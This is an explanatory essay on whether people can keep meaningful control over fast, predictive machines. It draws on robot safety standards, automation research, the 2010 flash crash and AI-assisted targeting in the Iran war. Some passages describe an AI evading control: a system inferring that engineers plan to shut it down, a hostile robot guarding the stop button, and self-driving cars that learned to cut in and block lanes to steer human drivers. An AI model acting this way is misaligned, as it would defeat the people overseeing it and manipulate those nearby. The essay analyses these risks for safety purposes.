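The table compares the four main definitions. For meaningful human control, it shows what is missing when a system fails one of the conditions.

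| Source | What people lose | Can they regain it? | Must the machine work against people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Control of one or more general-purpose AI systems | Only at extreme cost, if at all | Yes, in the scenarios they discuss |
| European Commission (the EU code) | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possibly | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | Perhaps never | No |
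| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | The machine's response to human reasons, or a person who is responsible for it | The conditions leave this open | No |

### Four levels

Chin and colleagues observe that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. The invented cases below illustrate four levels of control that are useful to distinguish with robots.

The smallest loss of control is a moment in which nobody can intervene. For example, a robot arm in a warehouse might swing a crate into a shelf in 200 milliseconds, before a worker can react. The worker then presses the stop button, and an engineer lowers the arm's speed limit.

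*One machine that nobody can stop* is a longer-lasting problem. Suppose a wheeled robot loses its radio link, and the only stop button that still works is the one on its casing. The robot forecasts where people will walk and keeps out of their way, as its designers intended, so it also avoids anyone who comes to press the button. Workers can't reliably shut it down, which is the kind of failure the EU code describes. But they could trap it with a few pallets or wait for its battery to run out, so this case falls well short of the safety report's definition.

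With *a fleet that nobody can correct*, each robot may still have a working switch. Imagine that a company sends a faulty update to 10,000 hospital delivery robots. They begin to leave some medicines on the wrong wards, and the same fault prevents them from accepting another update. A nurse can stop any one of them by hand, but stopping them all would leave the hospitals without deliveries. The harm depends on how long the company needs to find a remedy:

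wrong deliveries = robots × deliveries per hour × share that go wrong × hours until correction

If 10,000 robots each make four deliveries an hour and one delivery in a hundred goes wrong, a 12-hour delay in correcting the fault leads to 4,800 wrong deliveries. Correcting it in one hour would reduce this to 400. Whether the nurses react in 200 milliseconds or 300 makes practically no difference to these totals.

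The largest loss of control occurs when *a society can no longer change course*. This could happen if robots grew, packed and delivered nearly all of a country's food, few people remembered how to do it, and voters then wanted to depend on robots less. Every robot would stop on command, but the country would have food for three weeks and would need years to train enough farmers. Warwick made a similar argument about switching off the Internet.

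The argument about anticipation applies most directly to the crate and the wheeled robot. Forecasting someone's movements can help a robot finish an action before the person responds, or stay out of their reach. The delivery robots could cause the same trouble without forecasting anyone's movements, and the farming robots could cause theirs even if they were as slow as tractors.

Bengio and colleagues include predicting people among the abilities that might help an AI system escape control. But they mean inferring people's beliefs, motives and reasoning, which might let a system work out that engineers plan to shut it down. Forecasting how someone's arm will move doesn't give a system that ability. A program like Centaur, which predicts people's choices, comes somewhat closer to it.

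Warnings of catastrophe mostly concern whole fleets and societies. At the highest level of the warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures fail and there are few options for containing large-scale harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, whereas a robot arm can move faster than a person can react.

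A brief loss of control can lead to a larger one when a machine does something nobody can undo. For example, an autonomous weapon could fire by mistake and start a battle that no later command can stop. Competition can also lead to a larger loss. A company whose employees approve every robot movement will work more slowly than its rivals, so it has a reason to stop asking for approval. The robot wouldn't be taking control in that case, since the company would be giving it up to work faster.

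### Giving control away

People lose control of a machine when they want to direct, correct or stop it and can't. They give control away when they choose to let a machine make a decision they could make themselves, and they may be able to take it back. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering and braking but still chooses the destination, and can drive another car tomorrow. If carmakers stopped fitting steering wheels and people forgot how to drive, passengers would no longer be able to take back the control they had chosen to give up.

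It also matters who chooses to give up control. Chin and colleagues stress that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control. A warehouse owner who lets a program assign shifts chooses to give up control, but the workers lose whatever say they had without being asked.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to *superintelligent* AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. On this view, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to keep control once AI had proved better than they are at curing diseases or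 preventing disasters. Supporters say that, similarly, people should drive far less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

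The critics object that handing over decisions in this way leads people, step by step, towards giving up their free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that people concerned with AI safety very commonly expect a handover, but that they don't all welcome it.

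Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought even the automation of tasks might have to slow or stop in some cases, for instance if AI helped build its successors without adequate human supervision. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

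Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times (2026) noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

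The comparison with self-driving cars is a better argument for giving machines tasks than for giving them authority. A car can drive more safely than any person without deciding where the roads go or what the speed limit should be. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks captures this difference, but some cases are hard to classify. In a 2024 essay that Mills cites, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources among people, perhaps according to values derived from human ones. Distributing resources is much closer to governing than driving a car is.

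His rivals' position also has a difficulty. They sell systems that take over more and more work, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could hand over one task after another until it can no longer change course, even if nobody ever proposed a handover.

Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Much like Wiener's supervisor, someone who doesn't understand what a system is doing may not know when to stop it, even with days to decide.

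## Can people supervise machines that act faster than they do?

Engineers usually let a fast automatic system run by itself and have a person watch it, ready to step in if something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people do this job badly and that automation makes it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

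### The operator with nothing to do

Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and an operator who has seen everything work for months is unlikely to. A classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

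Operators' skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-judged actions, while someone out of practice tends to overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm within seconds can't do that.

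The machine's speed matters in only one part of the argument, where Bainbridge calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". A computer can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

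One solution is to have the computer decide more slowly, using methods the operator can follow, though this may be less efficient.

Bainbridge argues largely from general findings about attention, skill and memory, and the article includes no estimate of how often supervision fails. Most of the problems would also arise with a slow machine that rarely needed help.

### Drivers who have to take over

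Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton have since measured how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. They put 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car covers about 63 metres in 2 seconds and more than 800 metres in 26.

The drivers with the longest times had no reason to hurry, so they may have been able to act sooner. In experiments with a hazard ahead, the average time drivers take to regain control is typically 2 to 3.5 seconds. That is still around ten times as long as a simple reaction to a light, and a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

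Drivers who take over from an automated system may not be fully in control at first. Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. Like Bainbridge's operators, they had to work out what was happening while already responsible for the car.

The driver's main problem is not knowing where the other cars are or why the system needs help, and the faster the car is travelling, the less time there is to find out. The driver can have this problem even if the car processes information and reacts no faster than they do. A longer warning would give the driver more time, but the system can give one only if it detects early enough that it will need help.

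### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 9 percent on the day. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators traced much of the fall to trading programs responding to one another.

At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

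In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, and together ended up with only about 200 more than before. The volume made it look as if there were plenty of buyers, but few firms wanted to keep what they bought.

The exchange disputed how much the large order had contributed. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he intended to cancel. Whichever account is right, prices fell faster than people could find out why. A trader could easily have pressed a key within those 14 seconds, but the regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

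Speed was therefore the main problem, though a badly chosen rule made it worse. The selling program used high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, and it had no instruction to slow down if the price collapsed.

The exchanges undid some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from their values shortly before. People had briefly lost control, but they could partly reverse the harm because it consisted of entries in a ledger.

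### Targeting in the Iran war

Military commanders can't undo a missile strike. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. US forces also used AI to protect aircrews, cutting the time needed to send them intelligence about threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

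A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people can review targets in parallel. The average time available for each is:

review time per target = reviewers × hours each spends reviewing / targets

Ten reviewers who each worked ten hours would have six minutes for each of 1,000 targets. A hundred reviewers would have an hour for each. Hiring more people can therefore make up for a large volume of decisions, but it wouldn't help anyone stop a robot arm within 200 milliseconds.

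In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that military operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate, which he thinks makes meaningful human control increasingly difficult. He adds that a flaw in the software's design can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the combining of intelligence.

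On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though counts differ. US officials cited in media reports confirm that US forces were involved. By 26 November, the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its investigation, so most public information about the causes comes from leaks and journalists.

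The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* found that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Apparently, the targeting information was older than the fence, or nobody had updated it.

Three sources told CNN that people had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. An official quoted by the television station KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

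Accounts differ most over AI's role. Despite its title, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased review that reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as one of several contributing factors, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). Both could be true, since a person can approve a recommendation without checking its basis.

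If these reports are right, bad information was the main problem, and the volume of decisions probably made people less likely to correct it. The fence had been there for at least nine years, and a reviewer with a recent photograph and a few minutes might well have noticed it, with no need for fast reflexes.

A similar disaster happened long before AI, in 1988, when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing military practice can make the same errors faster. Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

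US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Automated checks could catch old data that a tired analyst would miss. But there were already automatic warnings before the strike on Minab, and they were not an advance limit because people could ignore them. Software that blocked any target without a recent photograph would be one, provided commanders under pressure couldn't turn the rule off.

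### Setting limits in advance

Limits set in advance let people control fast machines without fast reflexes. Bainbridge came to much the same conclusion about failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors. Such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. Bainbridge writes that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

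The flash crash ended with such a response. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds, because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Nobody at the exchange had to understand the crash before the rule took effect. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading after a large price movement. The US stock market already had a market-wide one, but prices didn't fall far enough that afternoon to trigger it. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. At 20 percent, the market closes for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon. Trading stopped at the 7 percent threshold four times in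 March 2020.

Individual shares also have price limits. Each can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

These limits can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, they triggered more than 1,200 trading halts. Many were in funds that hold a collection of shares, which traders struggled to price when the shares inside them had stopped trading. Each halt followed the rules, but the people who wrote the rules hadn't foreseen the combined effect of so many.

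Stopping a machine works best if it is harmless once stopped. Bainbridge contrasts aircraft, which have to stay stable in the air, with plants that are simple and cheap to shut down and can do so automatically. Most robot arms are like those plants, but a humanoid carrying a pot of boiling water down stairs is closer to the aircraft.

Factories use several kinds of stop. With an *emergency stop*, a person presses a button to halt the robot, so it depends on someone noticing the danger. A *protective stop* happens automatically, for example when a worker breaks the beam of a light curtain. Engineers who have to work close to a moving robot may also hold an *enabling device*, a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while they hold it in the middle position. If startled, they tend to let go or clench their hand, and either action stops the robot.

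*Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for industrial robot installations, covers these stops, along with speed limits and minimum distances between people and robots. The current edition dates from February 2025.

### How far must a robot stay from a worker?

A robot without a fence can use *speed and separation monitoring*. Its sensors keep measuring the distance to the nearest worker, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too short. ISO set out this method in a 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. ISO has since incorporated the specification's content into its current standard, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company.

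The required separation is:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The six terms are distances:

- S_h is how far the worker can move before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors detect it.
- Z_d allows for error in the worker's measured position.
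- Z_r allows for error in the robot's position.

If the system doesn't measure how fast the worker is moving, it assumes that they are walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. Suppose the robot is moving towards them at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then needs 0.4 seconds to stop. The worker can cover 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 metres in that time. The robot moves 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it brakes and, if it slows at a steady rate, another 0.20 metres while braking. With 0.13 metres for C, 0.10 for Z_d and 0.02 for Z_r, the required separation is:

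0.80 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.13 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 1.35 metres

The table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster robot with the same response time and braking force. All distances are in metres.

| Robot speed | Worker's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Braking distance | Allowances | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
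| 2 m/s | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.69 |

If the worker is 1 metre away, the robot can therefore keep working at half a metre a second but not at 1 metre a second. A robot may move faster than the people it works with as long as it stays farther away from them.

The formula doesn't include the worker's reaction time, so the limit holds even if the worker doesn't react at all. If the robot stopped only when the worker pressed a button, and they needed 250 milliseconds to press it, the separation would have to increase by another 65 centimetres, even if they noticed the danger instantly. A faster response from the robot makes the limit easier to meet. If its response time fell from 100 to 20 milliseconds, it could work about 21 centimetres closer to the worker.

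This is a strong reply to step 3 of the argument, but only for certain machines. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard on the robots themselves, does not apply to military, police, medical or household robots, or to service robots in places open to the public. ISO has a separate standard for personal care robots, but Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards are not keeping pace with the technology.

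The calculation also assumes that the sensors work, the brakes haven't worn out and nobody has entered the wrong stopping time. An employer who wants more output can weaken the limit by raising the speed or shortening the allowances.

### Using forecasts to set the distance

Safety limits are usually based on the worst case for where a person might move. If a hand can move at 2 metres a second in any direction, then after 400 milliseconds it could be anywhere within 80 centimetres of where it started. A robot that keeps clear of that whole sphere will often stop for a worker who was only reaching for a screwdriver on the other side of the bench.

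Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replace this assumption with a forecast. Their network uses two seconds of camera footage of a person moving to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 400 milliseconds, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They then use *conformal prediction* to surround each forecast with a region that should contain the joint's true position a chosen percentage of the time.

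To find the size of the region, they run the network on recordings that they kept out of training. For each joint and each moment in a forecast, they calculate a score:

score = distance between forecast and true position / spread predicted by the network

They sort the scores and choose one near the top. With 99 recordings and a target of 90 percent, they would choose the 90th smallest. If that score were 2.5 and the network predicted a spread of 4 centimetres for a new movement, the region would be a sphere with a radius of 2.5 × 4 = 10 centimetres. The predicted spread may be too small or too large, and multiplying it by the score corrects for this.

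Etaat and colleagues set the ranges for their table tennis robot in a similar way, aiming for them to be right about 85 percent of the time. Thumm and colleagues aimed for 99.99 percent, because a range that misses a person's hand is worse than one that misses a ball. With fewer than 9,999 examples to choose from, even the largest score is too low for that rate.

Before each small step, a safety program called SARA shield adds a braking movement to the end of the robot's plan. It then checks whether any part of the robot could touch one of these regions, where the person might be, before the robot has stopped. If the plan passes, the robot takes the step. If it doesn't, the robot continues with the last plan that passed, which ends in a stop.

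The median region had a volume of 0.090 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.686 cubic metres given by the worst-case method. The difference in distance is smaller. Spheres with these volumes would have radii of about 28 and 55 centimetres, so the robot can work roughly twice as close to people.

### What the one-in-a-million figure covers

Robots that work beside people commonly have to meet *performance level d*, a grade in the safety standard ISO 13849-1. This requires, among other things, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Thumm and colleagues count a failure as dangerous if the robot touches a person after the safety program has judged its plan safe. They estimate the rate as follows:

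dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × chance that a forecast fails × chance that a failed forecast leads to contact

The program makes a check every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 an hour. A forecast fails if any joint leaves its region at any point, and the test put the chance of this at no more than 1.3 percent. To estimate the third number, the researchers simulated a robot moving objects around and placed people from the failed forecasts at random positions near it. Four of 265 billion placements led to contact. Allowing for chance, they could be very confident that the true share was below about 8 in 100 billion. This gives:

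900,000 × 0.013 × 0.000000000081 ≈ 0.00000095

The limit is therefore about 9.5 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, with 99.999 percent confidence under the test conditions. At that rate, one robot could run continuously for about 120 years before a failure became likely, but a fleet of 10,000 could have one every four or five days.

Calibrating the regions was essential. When Thumm and colleagues instead assumed that the errors followed a bell curve with the spread predicted by the network, contacts rose from four to 24,722, and the limit rose to about one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

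Prediction let the robot work closer to people, but the smaller regions also carry more risk. Their limit on dangerous failures was almost six times higher than the worst-case regions' limit of 1.6 in 10 million hours. A stricter version of the method reduced the limit to 0.19 in 10 million hours, though its median region was only 1.7 times smaller than the worst-case one. Prediction improves the trade-off between space and safety, but employers who install robots like this will still have to choose between them.

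The calculated rate just meets the requirement for performance level d, but the system as a whole doesn't. ISO 13849-1 also requires the system to detect its own faults and to be protected against software faults and failures that disable several parts at once. Thumm and colleagues say that their system has a single channel, with no backup hardware. If its only computer freezes, even a good forecast won't help. They also haven't yet guaranteed that forecasts will always arrive in time. On a powerful computer, a forecast took a median of 66 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres a second travels about 13 centimetres.

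The test was mild in some respects. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the risk grows in proportion to this time, someone who spent 23 minutes of each hour there would face up to 9.5 dangerous failures per million hours, far above the limit for level d. The 265 billion placements also reused just 436 failed forecasts, all from recordings of one actor filmed without a robot present. Adding more placements would improve the estimate of how often those failures would matter, but would not test any new movements.

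### When people move in unfamiliar ways

Conformal prediction works only if new movements are *exchangeable* with the ones used to set the regions, meaning that someone who saw the old and new cases shuffled together could not tell which were new. A worker who slips on a wet floor or wears a heavy coat can break this condition. The region may then miss the person much more often than one time in 10,000, and nothing in the calculation will show it.

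Even in the test, joints were outside their regions 1.6 times in 10,000, against a target of once. Thumm and colleagues also removed every recording in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres a second, because the worst-case method assumes that people never move that fast. The comparison is fair to both methods, but it leaves out sudden lunges, which are among the movements a safety system most needs to handle.

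The system tries to recognise unfamiliar situations with two monitors. One compares each camera image with the training images, and the other compares recent movement with the movements in the training data. If an image looks unfamiliar, the system discards the pose it estimated from that image and uses the one it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new forecast only when the movement looks familiar and the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise, it continues with its old forecast, which runs out within 400 milliseconds. Once that happens, the safety program can't approve any new movement by the robot, so the robot brakes.

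Thumm and colleagues found that reusing forecasts in this way reduced interruptions by 24 percent and raised the average error by only 1.9 percent. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover reused forecasts. The robot may therefore rely on an outdated prediction for up to 400 milliseconds after something strange happens.

The monitors did very well at telling ordinary images of people from pictures of tigers, and ordinary movements from recordings with the frames in the wrong order. But they flagged only two of the 436 real forecasting failures in the test. In the other 434, the monitors classed the person's recent movement as normal, and the person then moved in an unexpected way.

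Thumm and colleagues also tried the system on a real robot arm, and the arm stopped before the person could reach it in every case they tested. A robot could make the same check with worst-case regions whenever it rated a forecast as unreliable, and it would stop more often as a result. But if a worker reached calmly for a screwdriver and then snatched at a falling cup, the robot would have no sign that its forecast was unreliable until the hand had already changed direction.

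## Does being predicted weaken a person's power over a machine?

How much power people lose when a machine predicts them depends largely on how the machine uses its forecasts. It can use them to carry out what a person wants, to change what the person does, or to work against the person. For example, a robot that forecasts where a worker's hand will move could stop before touching it, or could reach a stop button before the worker does. Step 3 of the argument assumes something like the stop-button case, in which the machine works against the person.

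### Racing a robot to the stop button

Game theorists have a simple model of prediction between opponents, called *matching pennies*. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal their coins together. If the coins match, the first player wins a point from the second. If they differ, the second wins a point from the first. Suppose the first player is a robot that guesses the person's choice correctly with probability p. Its average gain per round is:

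p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A robot that is right 60 percent of the time gains 0.2 points a round on average, or 20 points in 100 rounds. At 90 percent, it gains 80 points in 100 rounds. If the person tosses the coin instead of choosing a side, the robot is right half the time and its average gain is zero.

Now suppose that a room has two stop buttons and that a hostile robot can block only one of them. It has to choose which before the person sets off. A person who picks a button at random gets through half the time, and with four buttons they would get through three times in four. But this works well only if the buttons are about equally good. If the person has a chance a of stopping the robot by running for button A when the robot leaves it free, and a chance b with button B, the best they can guarantee is:

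chance of stopping the robot = a × b / (a + b)

If both buttons always work, the person's chance of success is 1/2. If A works nine times in ten and B, at the far end of the room, works one time in ten, the chance is 0.09. To get that chance, the person has to run for B nine times out of ten, because the robot will usually be guarding A. If B never works, the person has only one useful movement, and their chance is zero.

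When there is only one button, a robot can block it by standing in front of it, without using machine learning to predict where a person will go. Moving randomly doesn't help the person, but forecasting the person's movements barely helps the robot either, because its advantage comes from knowing where the button is.

Choosing a button at random also fails against a robot fast enough to wait and see which one the person runs for, as the robot hand waits to see the player's move in rock, paper, scissors. Avoiding a one-on-one race with the robot is more effective. Two people can run for different buttons, an engineer can put the power switch in another room, and a limit set in advance doesn't require anyone to reach a button or switch.

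### Helping people do what they meant to do

Prediction can increase a person's power when the machine works for them. *Intuitive movement-based prosthesis control enables arm amputees to reach naturally* describes an artificial arm that people control by moving the remaining part of their own. A program uses the upper arm's movement and the goal's location to predict how the missing joints would have moved, then moves the artificial joints to match. Without this prediction, the arm would be harder for someone without an elbow to control. Twenty-nine people, seven of whom had lost an arm above the elbow, used it to pick up and place bottles in virtual reality, with median success rates above 99 percent.

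Horowitz and Patton (2015), in *I Meant to Do That*, tried to work out what people mean to do when something knocks them off course. Eight people held the handle of a robot and reached for targets 15 or 30 centimetres away. Occasionally the robot pushed the hand sideways for 150 milliseconds. Horowitz and Patton define the intended movement as the path the hand would have taken without the push. They calculate it from the hand's motion, the force on the handle and a model of the arm. For forces along a single line, the calculation amounts to:

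force the person planned = mass × acceleration − robot's push − springy pull of the arm

Suppose the moving part of the arm has a mass of 2 kilograms and accelerates to the left at 3 metres per second squared, which takes a net force of 6 newtons. If the robot pushes left with 8 newtons and the arm's natural springiness pulls right with 2, those two forces explain the whole movement, and the person planned no leftward force.

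In the experiment, the pushes sent people's hands well off course, but the calculated intention stayed straight for more than 150 milliseconds. This makes sense, because people can't change a plan until they feel that something is wrong. The intention then changed in five of the eight people, between 150 and 255 milliseconds after the hand left its path. The other three showed no detectable change.

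In principle, a machine could correct a person's movement during that first 150 milliseconds, before the person could. Smithsonian Magazine's *This “Psychic Robot” Can Read Your Mind* describes software that puts a bumped hand back on course before the person notices the bump, and a car that corrects an accidental jerk of the steering wheel. In the experiment, the robot pushed people's hands and took measurements, and the researchers calculated the people's intentions, but no machine corrected their movements.

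In *Reaching is Better When You Get What You Want* (2016), Horowitz, Madhavan and colleagues calculated 16 people's intentions in real time and showed them as a cursor, while a robot randomly pushed each person's hand, which was hidden by a screen. The cursor strayed from a straight line by 0.36 to 0.40 centimetres less than when it showed the hand's real position, but the hands strayed only 0.03 to 0.06 centimetres less. The program made the cursor do what people wanted but left their hands about as unsteady as before. This would be enough for a pilot whose aircraft followed the cursor, but not for someone trying to hold a cup of tea without spilling it.

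Horowitz and colleagues call any display that differs from what truly happens "a distortion and a deceit". In this case the distortion was welcome, as people reported that the task felt easier.

### Who decides what a person meant?

A machine that corrects people's movements leaves them in control as long as they can overrule it. Suppose a car combines the driver's steering with its own estimate of what the driver meant:

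steering = (1 − h) × driver's steering + h × estimated intention

Here h is the machine's share of the decision. The driver turns the wheel 20 degrees to the left to avoid a hole in the road, but the car estimates that they meant to go straight. If h is 0.5, the car steers as though the driver had turned the wheel 10 degrees, and the driver can still get the full 20 by turning it 40. If h is 0.9, they would have to turn it 200 degrees. If h is 1, turning the wheel has no effect.

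The choice of h matters most when the estimate is wrong, and the estimate is harder to get right for steering than the experiments with the handle might suggest. Horowitz and Patton's calculation subtracts a push from outside, which a sensor can measure. But an accidental jerk comes from the driver's own muscles, so the same calculation would count it as intended. To treat the jerk as a mistake, the car would need a model of what a sensible driver would do at that point in the road, and would then correct the driver towards that model. The driver and the model would agree most of the time. But they would disagree if the driver swerved around a child whom the car hadn't detected, and the driver would have only a fraction of a second to turn the wheel harder.

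People's sense of control is a poor guide to whether they could intervene. In *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment*, Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues (2026) gave 19 male students a virtual body with a robotic left forearm. A brace kept their real elbow straight. When they moved the upper arm close enough to a target, the robotic forearm bent towards it by itself, taking between 125 milliseconds and 4 seconds. After each set of 15 reaches, the students rated how much the arm's movements seemed to be their own.

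The ratings were highest when the forearm took one second to move, and significantly lower at 125 milliseconds and at 4 seconds. The low rating at the fastest speed makes sense, because the forearm finished moving before anyone could respond. But at the slowest speed people had plenty of time to adjust the movement with their upper arm, and they felt no more in control. Hapuarachchi and colleagues point out that people naturally take about a second to make such a reach. The students may have been judging whether the arm moved as they would have moved it.

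The fastest arm also caused the most discomfort, although people didn't rate it as significantly less competent than the one-second arm. Toyohashi University of Technology's *自律で動くロボット腕を人はどこまで自分と感じるのか* (2026) suggests that daily use might make a fast arm feel normal. If so, people could come to feel in control of movements that they have no time to interrupt. The arm always had the right target, so the study can't show how people would feel if an arm predicted the wrong one. The study also didn't include anyone who had lost an arm.

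### Cars that plan around other drivers

A machine can also use its forecasts to influence people. Most self-driving cars predict where other drivers will go and keep out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had a car take into account that its own movements change what other drivers do. They first used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that estimates what people value from how they behave, to model what a driver is trying to achieve. The car then chooses as follows:

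car's action = the action with the best result for the car, given the driver's best response to it

Suppose a driver loses 1 point by braking to let the car in and 100 points by hitting it. If the car starts to merge, the driver's best response is to brake, so the car merges. If the car predicted that the driver was too distracted or reckless to brake, it would wait. The sensible driver gives way because the car can predict that they will brake.

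Nobody programmed the car with tactics like this, but its planning produced several of them. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, and it blocked two lanes so that they would move to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. In a study with human drivers, Sadigh and colleagues found that the car could influence people's driving as it had planned.

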